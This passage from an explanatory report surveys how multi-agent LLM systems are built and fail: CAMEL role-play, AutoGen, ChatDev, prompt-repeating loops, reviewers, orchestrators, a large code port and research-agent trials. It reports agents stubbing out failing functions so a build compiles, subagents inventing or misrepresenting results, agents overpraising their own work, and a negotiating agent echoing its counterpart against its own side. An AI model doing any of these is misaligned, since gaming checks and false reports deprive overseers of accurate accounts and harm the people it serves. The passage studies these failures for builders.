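4. Either model reaches its limit on the amount of text it can handle.
5. The conversation reaches 40 messages.

Only the end marker relates to whether the task is finished, and it reflects the AI user's opinion, which was wrong about the trading bot.

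The researchers generated 25,000 conversations on general tasks, with 50 roles on each side and ten tasks for each pair of roles. The most common reason these conversations ended was that the assistant gave an instruction, so the rules against role flipping often failed. Coding conversations mostly ended because they reached the limit on text length, since programs take up a lot of text. Few conversations of either kind reached 40 messages.

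Two changes considerably increased the number of general conversations that ended with the end marker: dropping the requirement to begin with "Solution:" and end with "Next request", and giving both models a list of subtasks in advance. Both also reduced role flipping but produced significantly more empty promises, which a builder would have missed by counting only the conversations that ended properly.

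The limit of 40 messages is mainly there to control cost. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a model has to read the whole history before it writes each new message. Suppose every message is 200 tokens long. The second message requires the model to read 200 tokens of earlier messages, the third 400, and the fortieth 39 × 200 = 7,800. The total is

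200 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 200 × 780 = 156,000 tokens.

The two models write 8,000 tokens between them and read almost twenty times as many, even without counting the system prompts. A conversation of n messages of L tokens each requires L × n(n − 1) / 2 tokens of rereading. Doubling the conversation to 80 messages would double the writing to 16,000 tokens but roughly quadruple the rereading, to 632,000. The researchers warn that if the other conditions fail and the models keep thanking each other, one conversation could use thousands of calls to the model and cost hundreds of dollars.

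### An optional critic

A critic can join the conversation to keep it closer to what the person wants. The AI user proposes several instructions, and the critic picks one. The assistant then proposes several answers to that instruction, and the critic picks one of those. The critic can be a person or a third model whose prompt states the criteria for choosing.

In the example in *CAMEL*, a model playing a postdoc instructs a model playing a PhD student on a research proposal about discrimination by language models, and a third model plays a professor who acts as critic. The postdoc offers three ways to begin, and the professor picks the one that starts with a review of existing research because it gives the discussion more structure.

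The researchers compare this to tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to explore many possible sequences of moves. The resemblance is loose, because the critic judges each option by reading it and doesn't explore where it leads. Unless the critic is a person, it also has no information that the other two models lack. But a human critic has to read several proposals at every step instead of one, which takes up the time that the AI user was supposed to save.

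### Did role-playing give better answers?

The researchers drew 100 tasks at random from the general conversations and 100 from the coding ones, and compared the result of each conversation with a single answer to the same task from gpt-3.5-turbo. A long dialogue is hard to compare with an answer, so GPT-4 first rewrote each dialogue as a single answer. People voted only on the general tasks, because code is hard to assess without running it. They saw the two texts side by side without knowing where they came from. GPT-4 also judged the pairs, scoring each text from 1 to 10.

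| Tasks | Judge | Role-playing won | Single answer won | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | People (453 votes) | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| General | GPT-4 | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| Coding | GPT-4 | 76% | 24% | 0% |

These margins are too large to be chance, even though 453 votes on 100 tasks is only four or five per task. It is much less clear that having one model instruct another caused them.

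A conversation could last up to 20 rounds, while the single model had only one attempt. The single model might have done as well if it had put the same effort into drafting and revising its answer, and a later section covers such comparisons. When the researchers told the single model to reason step by step, GPT-4 still preferred the role-playing result, by 68% to 28%, but the single model again had only one attempt.

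GPT-4's rewriting may matter even more. The researchers used it to hide the telltale format of the dialogues, and chose GPT-4 because it could take in longer texts. They told it to rely only on the conversation and to keep all the explanations and code. But a stronger model that turns a rambling dialogue into one answer will probably improve its order and wording, and perhaps correct some mistakes. The researchers didn't have GPT-4 rewrite the single answers too, which would have been an easy control, so when GPT-4 acted as judge it compared its own prose with another model's.

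The votes also measure which text people preferred, not whether it was correct or finished. The researchers acknowledge that voters may favour longer answers, and the role-playing results were generally more extensive. One task called for a tool that analyses film footage and suggests the best cuts. The role-playing result includes Python scripts that split a video into frames, reassemble it and track faces, but none of them suggests a cut. The single answer is six vague steps. Another task called for illustrations of the digestive system for teaching. The role-playing result describes the organs and their common disorders, and the single answer restates the assignment.

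In both cases a voter would be right to choose the role-playing text, although it doesn't complete the task. The single answer about the digestive system also suggests that the baseline was weaker than it needed to be. The task specifier had described an artist and a doctor working together without making a clear request, and a model may well paraphrase such a description. A clearer prompt might have closed some of the gap.

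Many of the judged conversations had presumably ended in role flipping, since this was the most common ending and the researchers picked the tasks at random. Results from the judged conversations still won about three-quarters of the votes, most likely because voters rewarded the amount of useful material, which even an unfinished conversation can contain.

The researchers describe the human and GPT-4 verdicts as highly aligned. People and GPT-4 did choose role-playing at similar rates overall, but GPT-4 chose the single answer more than twice as often as people did. Similar overall rates also don't show that people and GPT-4 agreed on individual tasks.

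The evaluation supports the fairly narrow claim that, in 2023, when a stronger model edited a long conversation between two copies of a weak model, people preferred the result to the weak model's first answer.

### A partner that runs the code

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework for building conversations between models, programs and people. The assistant's usual partner is a "user proxy", which doesn't have to contain a language model. If a person types a message, the user proxy passes it on. If not, it runs whatever code the assistant has written and sends back the output, including any errors. The assistant is prompted to fix errors and try again, and to write "TERMINATE" when it has finished. The developer can also limit the number of automatic replies.

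The user proxy is much less versatile than an AI user because it can't plan or choose the next step, but it brings new information into the conversation by running code. It would have reported the wrong call to execute_trade as soon as it ran that line, whereas *CAMEL*'s stock trader could only give an opinion on the code.

Wu and colleagues tested this arrangement on the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a standard mathematics benchmark with known answers. GPT-4 solved 69.48% with the user proxy and 55.18% alone. Unlike the votes used to evaluate role-playing, these scores measure correctness. But they don't isolate the benefit of conversation, because GPT-4 alone couldn't run code.

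They also report that *CAMEL* "cannot effectively solve problems in most cases", mainly because it can't run code or use tools. Their project competes with *CAMEL*, and their tests were preliminary and included mathematics problems that role-playing was not designed for. But the trading bot example is consistent with their explanation.

AutoGen also supports a group chat, in which a manager picks the next speaker and passes each message to everyone. For new applications, the researchers advise starting with a person who can reply at every turn, so that the person sees unusual cases while they are still easy to fix. They advise turning off human input only after the system has worked on a small scale.

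### A partner that answers questions

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also pairs models, but gives each pair a smaller job. It imitates a software company, with models in roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. The work is divided into design, coding and testing, and these into five subtasks. In each subtask one model instructs and another carries out the instructions, under system prompts modelled on those in *CAMEL*. Only the result of a subtask, not the discussion behind it, passes to the next phase, which limits the build-up of old mistakes and the amount of text the models must reread.

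ChatDev also drops the ban on questions. During code completion, review and testing, the assistant can ask for details before it answers, such as the exact name of a missing library. The researchers call this a deliberate "role reversal", which would have ended a conversation in *CAMEL*. Without it, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 84%, and the share with no unfinished placeholder code fell from 56% to 47%. The difference between the two systems makes some sense, because the other model may know a library's name or can find it in an error message, unlike the password to a calendar.

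A subtask ends after ten rounds or after two successive revisions leave the code unchanged. The second condition improves on the end marker because it depends on the code, although a program can stop changing while it is still wrong.

ChatDev's 88% is well above the 36% for GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system, but it measures only whether a program compiled and ran, not whether it did what the user had asked. ChatDev also used about 23,000 tokens per program, compared with 7,200 for GPT-Engineer, and took 148 seconds, compared with 16.

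Roles had a surprisingly large effect. When Qian and colleagues removed them from the prompts, only 58% of programs ran. But some of the roles also contained requirements. A programmer whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces built them, and without that role it wrote programs that worked only from the command line. This preference is useful if the user wants a graphical interface, but it could just as well go into the brief. The researchers recommend detailed requirements. Given only a vague request for a Snake game, the models produced a very basic one. The researchers considered the system better suited to prototypes than to complex real applications.

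### What became of these frameworks

By 2026, both AutoGen and ChatDev had moved away from their original designs. According to its project page, Microsoft's *AutoGen* will receive no new features, and new users should start with its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework. *What is AutoGen?*, a guide by the software vendor Atlan, dates this change to October 2025 and the successor's first full release to April 2026. Two of AutoGen's creators, Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, run a separate version called AG2.

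In the new framework, developers connect models and ordinary functions in a graph that determines the order in which they can run. According to Microsoft (2026), the available patterns include group chat, running agents in sequence, running them at the same time and handing work from one to another. The framework can also save its progress and involve a person during a run.

ChatDev changed similarly in January 2026. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release* describes a shift from the virtual software company to a general platform where users build their own systems of agents without writing code. The original version remains as a separate branch of the project.

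Both successors let people plan much of the sequence of work in advance, whereas *CAMEL* left every next step to the AI user. The announcements describe products and don't compare them with the old designs, so they are evidence of what developers wanted to build, but only weak evidence that free conversation between models works worse.

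## Repeated prompts, reviewers and managing agents

The AI user in *CAMEL* did nearly all of the person's jobs through conversation. Engineers who build agents that run for hours or days often assign each job to a separate, more specialized partner, which may be as simple as a one-line script.

### Repeating the prompt until a check passes

In 2025, the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley published such a script, which The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, quotes:

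`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

It passes a file of instructions to Claude Code, waits for the agent to stop and then does the same again, forever. Huntley named the technique Ralph, after the naive and very eager Ralph Wiggum in *The Simpsons*. The script has no termination condition, so a practical version adds a check:

1. The person saves the brief and a test of completion in files.
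2. The script starts a new session and sends the prompt.
3. The agent reads the files, does some of the work and notes its progress before it stops.
4. The script runs the test. If the work fails, the script returns to step 2, up to a fixed number of attempts.

Each session starts with an empty conversation, so the agent, unlike the models in Laban and colleagues' experiments, no longer has its earlier wrong answers in the conversation. The mistakes may still be in the code.

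Because the conversation is empty, the files must hold anything the agent needs to remember. AI Engineer (2026), a conference's write-up of a talk, describes how Anthropic arranged this in November 2025. A first agent turned a short request into a list of features, a progress file and a record of which features passed their tests. Each later session began by reading the progress file. The team kept the feature list in JSON, a format for structured data, because its models were less likely to overwrite it than a Markdown document. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working version of this pattern in an evening, and that most of what the large companies have added makes it recoverable, secure and observable.

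Starting a new session also solved a problem that summarising the conversation did not, according to a March 2026 Anthropic engineering post on long-running agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be the limit on how much text it could handle. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and the engineer removed the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the same example to warn that such workarounds become outdated as models improve, so builders should try removing them whenever the model changes.

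Agents still stop too early for other reasons. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a note on the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models. According to the note, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time ran out, which a script could have done.

The script takes over deciding when the work is finished, and until then it tells the agent to carry on. It suits tasks where a program can recognise success and a failed attempt does little harm. The shop owner's 20 past orders would work as a test, provided the agent can't edit the accountant's figures. It should also be hard to pass the test without doing the work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes asking agents to get a large program to compile. Some of them replaced the functions that caused errors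 with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but do nothing.

### Returning faults to the model that did the work

Sumner's remedy was to have other models reject such workarounds. A reviewer of this kind takes over correcting and part of ending the work:

1. The agent finishes a piece of work.
2. A second model, in a separate conversation, receives the result and the criteria but not the agent's reasoning.
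3. The reviewer tries out the result, if it can, and lists the faults.
4. The agent or a third model repairs them, and the reviewer looks again until the work passes or the attempts run out.

The separate conversation matters because models judge their own work poorly. In the March post, the Anthropic engineer reports that agents confidently praised work that a person could see was mediocre, especially in design, where no test gives a clear yes or no. A separate reviewer also tended to be generous, but making it sceptical was much easier than making the agent critical of its own work.

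Even so, the reviewer took several rounds of work. In early runs it found real faults but classed them as unimportant and approved the result. The engineer now corrected the reviewer instead of the program, by reading its logs for judgments he or she disagreed with and rewriting its prompt.

The finished reviewer used a tool that controls a web browser, so it could click through the running program as a customer would. Before each stage, it also agreed with the working agent on what would count as done. For one stage, the level editor of a program for making video games, they agreed on 27 criteria.

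The engineer compared this system with a single agent given the same one-sentence request. The single agent's game maker looked fine, but the characters in the finished game didn't respond to the controls. The larger system produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. Each was run only once, and the larger system also had a planner that expanded the request into 16 features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reviewer.

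With Opus 4.6, the engineer ran the reviewer only at the end, because the agent could do much of the work reliably without it. The reviewer still found gaps in a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, such as a record button that switched on and off but recorded nothing. It was less useful for judging whether the music sounded good, because it couldn't hear it. The engineer concluded that a reviewer is worth paying for when the task is just beyond what the model does reliably alone.

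### Why new evidence helps

Clicking the record button gives a reviewer information that was not in the code. Earlier research suggests that such information matters a good deal. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 review their own answers to reasoning problems. When the models had only their own text to work from, their answers generally did not improve and often got worse. The answers improved when the researchers used the correct solutions to tell the models when to stop revising, but nobody has those solutions in ordinary use.

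A little arithmetic shows how a review can do harm. Let p be the share of answers that are right at first, g the share of wrong answers that the review corrects, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. The review changes the score by

(1 − p) × g − p × b.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of wrong answers (g = 0.3) and spoils 5% of right ones (b = 0.05). If 60% of the answers were right before review, the score rises by 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.09, to 69%. If 90% were right, the change is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.015, and the score falls to 88.5%. The same reviewer therefore helps a weak model but slightly harms a strong one, which fits the engineer's experience with Opus 4.6. A reliable test reduces b to nearly zero, because an answer that passes can be left alone. It also tends to raise g, since an error message often shows where the fault is.

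The newer evidence comes mostly from engineering reports, not controlled experiments, and it doesn't show that rereading is useless. Sumner's reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong, and they found serious bugs. In one, the code handed a data channel to a software library to close a moment later, but Rust freed the channel's memory immediately. The library would have kept using that memory and then freed it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible. A reviewer could catch the bug by reading because it had knowledge of how the library worked and hadn't been given the first model's reasons for thinking the code was right. Sumner doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewers raised, so g and b are unknown.

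Tests also miss requirements that nobody thought to test. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a small number-guessing game that passed all 43 of its tests. A model then compared the project with its written goal, statement by statement, and found three gaps without running anything new. One was that the goal prohibited network use, but no test would have failed if the game had used the network.

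So a reviewer needs something to compare the work with, preferably the behaviour of the real thing. A reviewer that has only the agent's answer and a request to think again is probably better left out.

### Planning and handing out the work

An orchestrator takes over most of the choosing of next steps:

1. It turns the brief into a plan.
2. It divides the plan into parts that depend on each other as little as possible.
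3. It gives each subagent one part, the constraints that apply and a description of what to return.
4. It checks what comes back, combines it and hands out the next parts.

The planner in Anthropic's March experiments did the first step. Without it, the agent started building straight away and produced a program with fewer features. The engineer told the planner to avoid fine technical detail, because a mistake in the plan would spread to everything built on it. A planner can also add things that the person never asked for, as *CAMEL*'s task specifier did. For example, the game maker had a built-in assistant that generated parts of the game, because the engineer's standing instructions told the planner to look for such features. The shop owner would therefore want to read the plan before anyone built it.

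Subagents that share files can easily undo each other's work. About two minutes after Sumner had many agents start translating files in parallel, one ran a command that set aside all the agents' unsaved changes, another restored them, and a third command discarded everything. He banned all such commands and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code.

Subagents' reports can also be false. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The orchestrator caught all five, but it had explicit instructions to double-check.

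The largest of these projects need very little conversation with a person. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked on the same code without active human intervention. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they wrote a compiler, which is a program that turns another program's text into instructions a processor can run. It was 100,000 lines long and could build the Linux operating system's kernel for three kinds of processor.

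An orchestrator makes sense when the work is too big for one conversation and divides into parts that can be checked separately. The tax repair is small and its parts depend on each other, so one agent would be enough. A later section uses controlled comparisons to examine whether a team does better than a single agent with the same budget.

### Answering in the person's place

None of these partners can make the decisions the shop owner reserved for herself. She instructed the agent in her brief to set such questions aside and work on something else. Another option is Grabowski's system, in which a model answers provisionally and the person reviews the answers afterwards.

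The Spec Growth Engine keeps a written specification for each part of a program. A program that doesn't use a language model checks that the code matches the specifications. It also sorts changes by what they could break, and a person must approve the serious ones. When an agent needs a decision it isn't authorized to make, it files a request with the proposed wording and the reason. The agent can't approve the request itself, but it continues working as if the request will be approved.

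In a supervised run, the requests wait for the person. Three of Grabowski's later runs ended with two, nine and six items waiting. In an unsupervised run, a reviewing model deals with the requests between rounds of work:

1. It accepts or rejects each request exactly as worded. It never rewords one.
2. If its stated confidence is below 0.6, it gives no answer, and the request stays open for the person.
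3. The engine records each answer in the project's architecture file, naming the model as the one that gave it.
4. After a rejection, the agent has to redo the work that assumed a yes. Some acceptances also send it back to make the change that they authorise.
5. Any change to the architecture file needs the person's approval, so every answer goes on her list. If she rejects one, the engine blocks the project until the agent has taken back the work that depends on it.

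Grabowski doesn't explain the ban on rewording, but one benefit is that the person sees the agent's proposal and a yes or no. If the stand-in could edit requests, it would be writing its own requirements, and she would have to work out which parts came from whom.

The confidence rule is less convincing. The model rates its own confidence, and Grabowski doesn't test whether answers rated 0.6 are right about 60% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues report that in their earlier tests, leading models were still bad at telling whether they had succeeded. A stand-in that is confident but wrong would pass the threshold, so catching its errors depends on the person's review at the end.

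The stand-in may also accept certain breaking changes to the contract between two parts of the program, but only after the engine confirms that every part relying on the old contract has moved to the new one and passed its tests. Grabowski used the guessing game in one supervised and one unsupervised run. The supervised run took 15 minutes and ended with one request waiting. The unsupervised run took 32 minutes, and the stand-in accepted one breaking change, with a confidence of 0.70.

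The list of decisions at the end of the unsupervised run left out this change, because the list covered only decisions made between rounds and this one was made during a round. A later check found the change in another record, and Grabowski has since fixed the fault. It was a small slip in a toy project, but the design depends on the person seeing every decision made for her. The account also mentions no request that the stand-in answered in this run, so it gives no evidence of how well the 0.6 rule works. One model played every role, so the stand-in was reviewing work by a copy of itself.

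This stand-in takes over choosing and, provisionally, permitting. It decides questions about the program's design, unlike the models in a later section, which approve individual actions before an agent takes them. It suits decisions that the person can easily reverse. The shop owner could let it accept "the shop pays the rounding difference" at noon and overrule it that evening, as long as no customer had been charged in between.

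### A port and two rejected papers

Two accounts from July 2026 show how far these designs can go and where they fail. One is by Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. He wanted to move Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

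Before starting the translation, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the results became a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. In each workflow, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents were working at once.

None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflows assigned to the agents as tasks. Failing tests became the next set of tasks. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without being changed, and they make over a million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

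The whole suite passed on all six platforms 11 days after the start, and Sumner merged the new code. About 50 workflows had translated 535,496 lines for around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke) that the tests missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks alike in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code. This confirms that Anthropic ships the new version to users, but it doesn't show how good that version is.

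Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a much more open-ended job. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when data in tables has changed. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credit to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The people who wrote the original paper graded the agent's version.

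The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing set-ups and produced finished documents. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software running the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The graders thought the initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but that the agents had dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

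Each agent had several AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found, including hand-picked examples and conclusions that went far beyond the evidence. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a paper in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than designing a better experiment. They also gave too much weight to one outside reviewing tool that was more lenient than the others. A second test on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

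An external check seems to explain much of the difference. Bun's old version defined what the new one should do, and each failed test gave an agent a specific next task. So the tests largely set the goal, showed what to correct and determined when the work was finished. An agent gets much less guidance from a rejected paper, because a reviewer who writes "the experiment is too weak" hasn't specified which experiment would be strong enough. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, made a similar distinction when he reviewed Carlini's compiler. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises Lattner's view that rewriting and translation are becoming work for AI, while design and judgment matter more.

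But the two cases differ in too many other ways to prove it. The port used a newer model and a budget 55 times as large, though the research agents left over half of theirs unspent. Sumner, who knew the old code thoroughly, watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and rewrote their instructions when something went wrong. The research agents had no expert to redirect them. Translation also requires less invention than research, whether or not there are tests.

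Selection and bias also weaken this evidence. Sumner works for the company that makes the model, and people rarely write long posts about ports that failed. The graders knew that an AI had written the research papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the researchers disclose that they were known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

Comparing tasks within the research runs gives better evidence, because the model, budget and supervision were the same throughout. The agents did well when a machine gave them a clear response, such as a crashed job or an error message, and badly when they had to judge whether an experiment was convincing. But an available check is not enough if nothing enforces it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, though a short script could have caught this.

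## How conversations between models go wrong

Someone who leaves two models to work together can usually judge them only by the log, the record of their messages and tool calls. *CAMEL* identified its four faults from such logs. Since 2025, several groups have counted how often faults like these occur and tested repairs, so builders now have some idea of what to look for first.

### One model speaks for the other side

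Echoing is when a model drops its assigned role and takes on its partner's language or aims. For example, an AI user standing in for the shop owner might write to the coding agent, "I've corrected the formula for you. Is there anything else I can help with?" The AI user has corrected nothing and has stopped giving instructions.

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) measured this failure in over 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer agent and a seller agent dealing in hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each agent had private instructions, its own tools and a secret scoring rule that defined a good deal. Pairing 22 customer models with three sellers gave 66 configurations.

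In the hotel scenario, the published instructions gave the customer agent a budget of $150 a night. It gained a point for every dollar below that, lost one for every dollar above, and gained three for late checkout. In one conversation, the hotel agent offered to add late checkout for $20, which brought the price to $160. The customer agent replied "I've saved that offer for you", listed what its partner would be getting, and asked whether it could help with anything else or the partner wanted to finalize the booking. It had neither accepted nor haggled, but the hotel agent took this as a yes and booked the room. Under those instructions, the customer agent had given up 20 points for an extra worth three.

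A completion score would count this and every other echoing case in the study as a success, because the researchers looked for echoing only in runs that ended in a completed transaction, about 93% of the total. Some echoes do no harm, though. In another hotel conversation, the customer agent had already booked at $140 when it wrote "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel". The echoing rate includes both kinds of case, so it doesn't measure money lost.

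Averaged over the three kinds of deal, models' echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply deals. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, echoed in 11.5% of conversations, less often than many much larger models, so size didn't explain the differences. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for the others. More reasoning effort made no difference.

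The first out-of-role message came at turn 7.6 on average. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the model's attention to its instructions fades as the conversation grows. But most of these conversations ended within about ten turns, so turn eight was also roughly when the parties confirmed the deal, and a customer could most easily borrow a hotel's phrases when confirming. Under either explanation, the closing messages are the best place to start looking for out-of-role messages.

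GPT-4o judged which conversations contained echoing, and agreed with human reviewers in 91.1% of a sample. Other models were much quicker to find it. On a set where GPT-4o flagged 28% of conversations, GPT-4.1 flagged 46%. The researchers conclude that their rates may be too low, but their own human check doesn't support this. People confirmed about 87% of the cases GPT-4o flagged and, to judge by the published error rates, found echoing in only about 4% of those it passed. Applied to the 28%, this gives

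0.28 × 0.87 + 0.72 × 0.04 ≈ 0.27,

or almost the same rate. The stricter judges were probably raising false alarms. A builder who wants to know whether a repair worked should therefore use the same judge before and after it.

The most likely cause is training, which teaches chat models to be the helpful side of a conversation. This would explain why customer agents echoed more than seller agents did. In one reasoning trace, a Gemini customer agent planned to report back to "the user", apparently treating the hotel as the person it served. Most models never echoed in a medical consultation, where doctor and patient have more distinct roles, though one patient agent did interpret its own blood sugar readings for the doctor.

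Telling the customer agent to represent only the customer's interests didn't stop the echoing. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in 64–73% of conversations, depending on the prompt. A fixed response format worked better. Each agent had to state its role in one field and write its message in another, and only the message went to its partner. Echoing fell to 9%, but only GPT and Claude Sonnet models were tested. Comparing that figure with the overall average exaggerates the benefit, because the average includes the Gemini models, one of which had the highest echoing rate.

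Another approach was to append a reminder of the role to the agent's own last message every few turns, but this failed badly. One customer agent that was already speaking as the hotel copied the reminder's heading into its reply and kept speaking as the hotel. A role field at least comes before the message it is meant to influence.

### Mixed-up labels and fading characters

Some role confusion may come from the program that connects the models. Chat software normally labels each message as the user's or the assistant's. If the program gives both models the same labelled transcript, the labels can't be right for both, and one model may mistake its partner's advice for its own.

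Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating conversations between a simulated client and a responder, rewrite the history from each speaker's viewpoint. The program stores every message with the name of its actual speaker. Before a model's turn, it relabels that model's messages as its own and the others as its partner's, without changing their words or order. For example:

| Stored message | Label the client sees | Label the responder sees |
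|---|---|---|
| Client: "I can't sleep before exams." | Self | Partner |
| Responder: "What keeps you awake?" | Partner | Self |

In tests of nine pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, people found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with an ordinary shared history, depending on the pairing. They found none when the history was rewritten.

The count of zero echoes in conversations with a rewritten history is slightly uncertain. According to the main text, people read all of these conversations, but according to a table caption, they checked only those that a model judge had flagged. If the caption is right, the judge may have missed some echoes, as it did in the ordinary conversations.

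Correct labels are also not enough on their own. The echoing study's published code suggests that each customer agent already saw its own messages under the assistant's label, and many echoed anyway. SPASM's clients were asking for advice, whereas those customers were negotiating with a partner that had different aims. Still, relabelling takes very little work, so it makes sense for a builder to check the labels before trying anything else.

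Persona drift is a slower fault in which a model's character stops matching its description, whether or not it takes on its partner's role. It matters most for simulated users. A customer described as blunt and anxious may be calm and gracious by turn fifteen, and the conversation then no longer tests how an assistant handles anxious customers.

The drift can be hard to see in the log, so Luo and Laban questioned the client directly. Before the conversation and at intervals during it, they asked a separate copy of the client, with the same instructions and history, questions such as "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" The copy kept the questions out of the real conversation. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then converted the answers. With v₀ for the first answer and vₜ for the answer at turn t,

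drift = 1 − cos(v₀, vₜ).

Drift is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as the answers diverge, up to a maximum of 2. Rewriting the history reduced drift by 0.006 to 0.042, depending on the model and the question. The smallest reduction, in DeepSeek's answers about motivation, could easily be due to chance.

This measure can also penalize realistic behaviour. One question asked how the client copes with stress, and a person who had just received good advice might well change their answer. A high score is a reason to read the conversation, but it doesn't prove that the character has failed.

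### Repetition, guessing and poor checks

Models that share a goal have less reason to confuse their roles, but they can fail in many other ways. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Gonzalez, Stoica and colleagues (2025) collected traces (full logs) from seven multi-agent systems working on over 200 tasks. Six expert annotators developed categories of failure by reading traces and describing what went wrong, then tested whether different readers applied the categories in the same way.

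The final version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* bases its categories on 150 traces. It reports that annotators agreed at κ = 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model then did most of the labelling, and the collection grew to over 1,600 traces. The frequencies in the table come from the April 2025 version and are shares of all faults found, not of all runs.

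| Group | What the log shows | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, 41.8% | Repeats a finished step | 17.1% |
| | Breaks a requirement of the task | 11.0% |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 9.8% |
| | Loses earlier parts of the conversation | 3.3% |
| | Acts outside its role | 0.5% |
| Misalignment between agents, 36.9% | Does something other than what it reasoned | 14.0% |
| | Guesses instead of asking for clarification | 11.7% |
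| | Wanders off the task | 7.2% |
| | Restarts the conversation for no reason | 2.3% |
| | Withholds useful information | 1.7% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 0.2% |
| Verification, 21.3% | Ends too early | 7.8% |
| | Checks nothing or only part of the result | 6.8% |
| | Checks the result wrongly | 6.7% |

Repeating finished steps and failing to stop make up over a quarter of the faults. They are among the easiest to detect, since a program can compare each message or tool call with earlier ones. Guessing is much harder to spot, because the reader has to trace each fact an agent used to its source.

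Verification faults are probably more important than their share suggests, because a poor check counts as one fault but can let several others through to the finished work.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, the imitation software company from 2023. On a test of around 30 programming tasks, clearer role instructions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, from 25% to about 34%. A redesign with a stronger final check raised it by 15.6 points over the original. Both gains are worthwhile, but they amount to roughly three and five more successes. Even the better version failed on more than half of the tasks.

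The exact frequencies of these faults may not hold for current systems. Cemri and colleagues list models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and CodeLlama, and a newer model may repeat itself less. The types of fault are more likely to still apply.

### Early agreement on a wrong answer

Ignored input is almost absent from that table, but Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that it is one of the main faults in debates. In a debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The difference makes sense because a programmer and a tester depend on each other's output, while each debater already has its own answer.

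The researchers ran 7,300 debates on questions about medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects, using open models of various sizes. They built their categories from the 3,211 that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. Models did most of the sorting, and people checked a sample of 200.

The six categories cover reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery from errors, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. One debate can have faults in several of them. Recovery faults appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus faults in 83.4%. These percentages can't be compared directly with those of Cemri and colleagues, which are shares of all faults and add up to 100%.

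Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 successful debates, without telling the labelling model how they had ended. Some 91% contained at least one fault.

| Fault | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

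The last two rows are narrower faults within the broad categories. Mistakes in reasoning were equally common in both groups, so counting them wouldn't help predict which debates fail. Premature consensus is more informative. In the log, the models move to the same answer without checking the evidence for it, often as soon as they have seen each other's answers.

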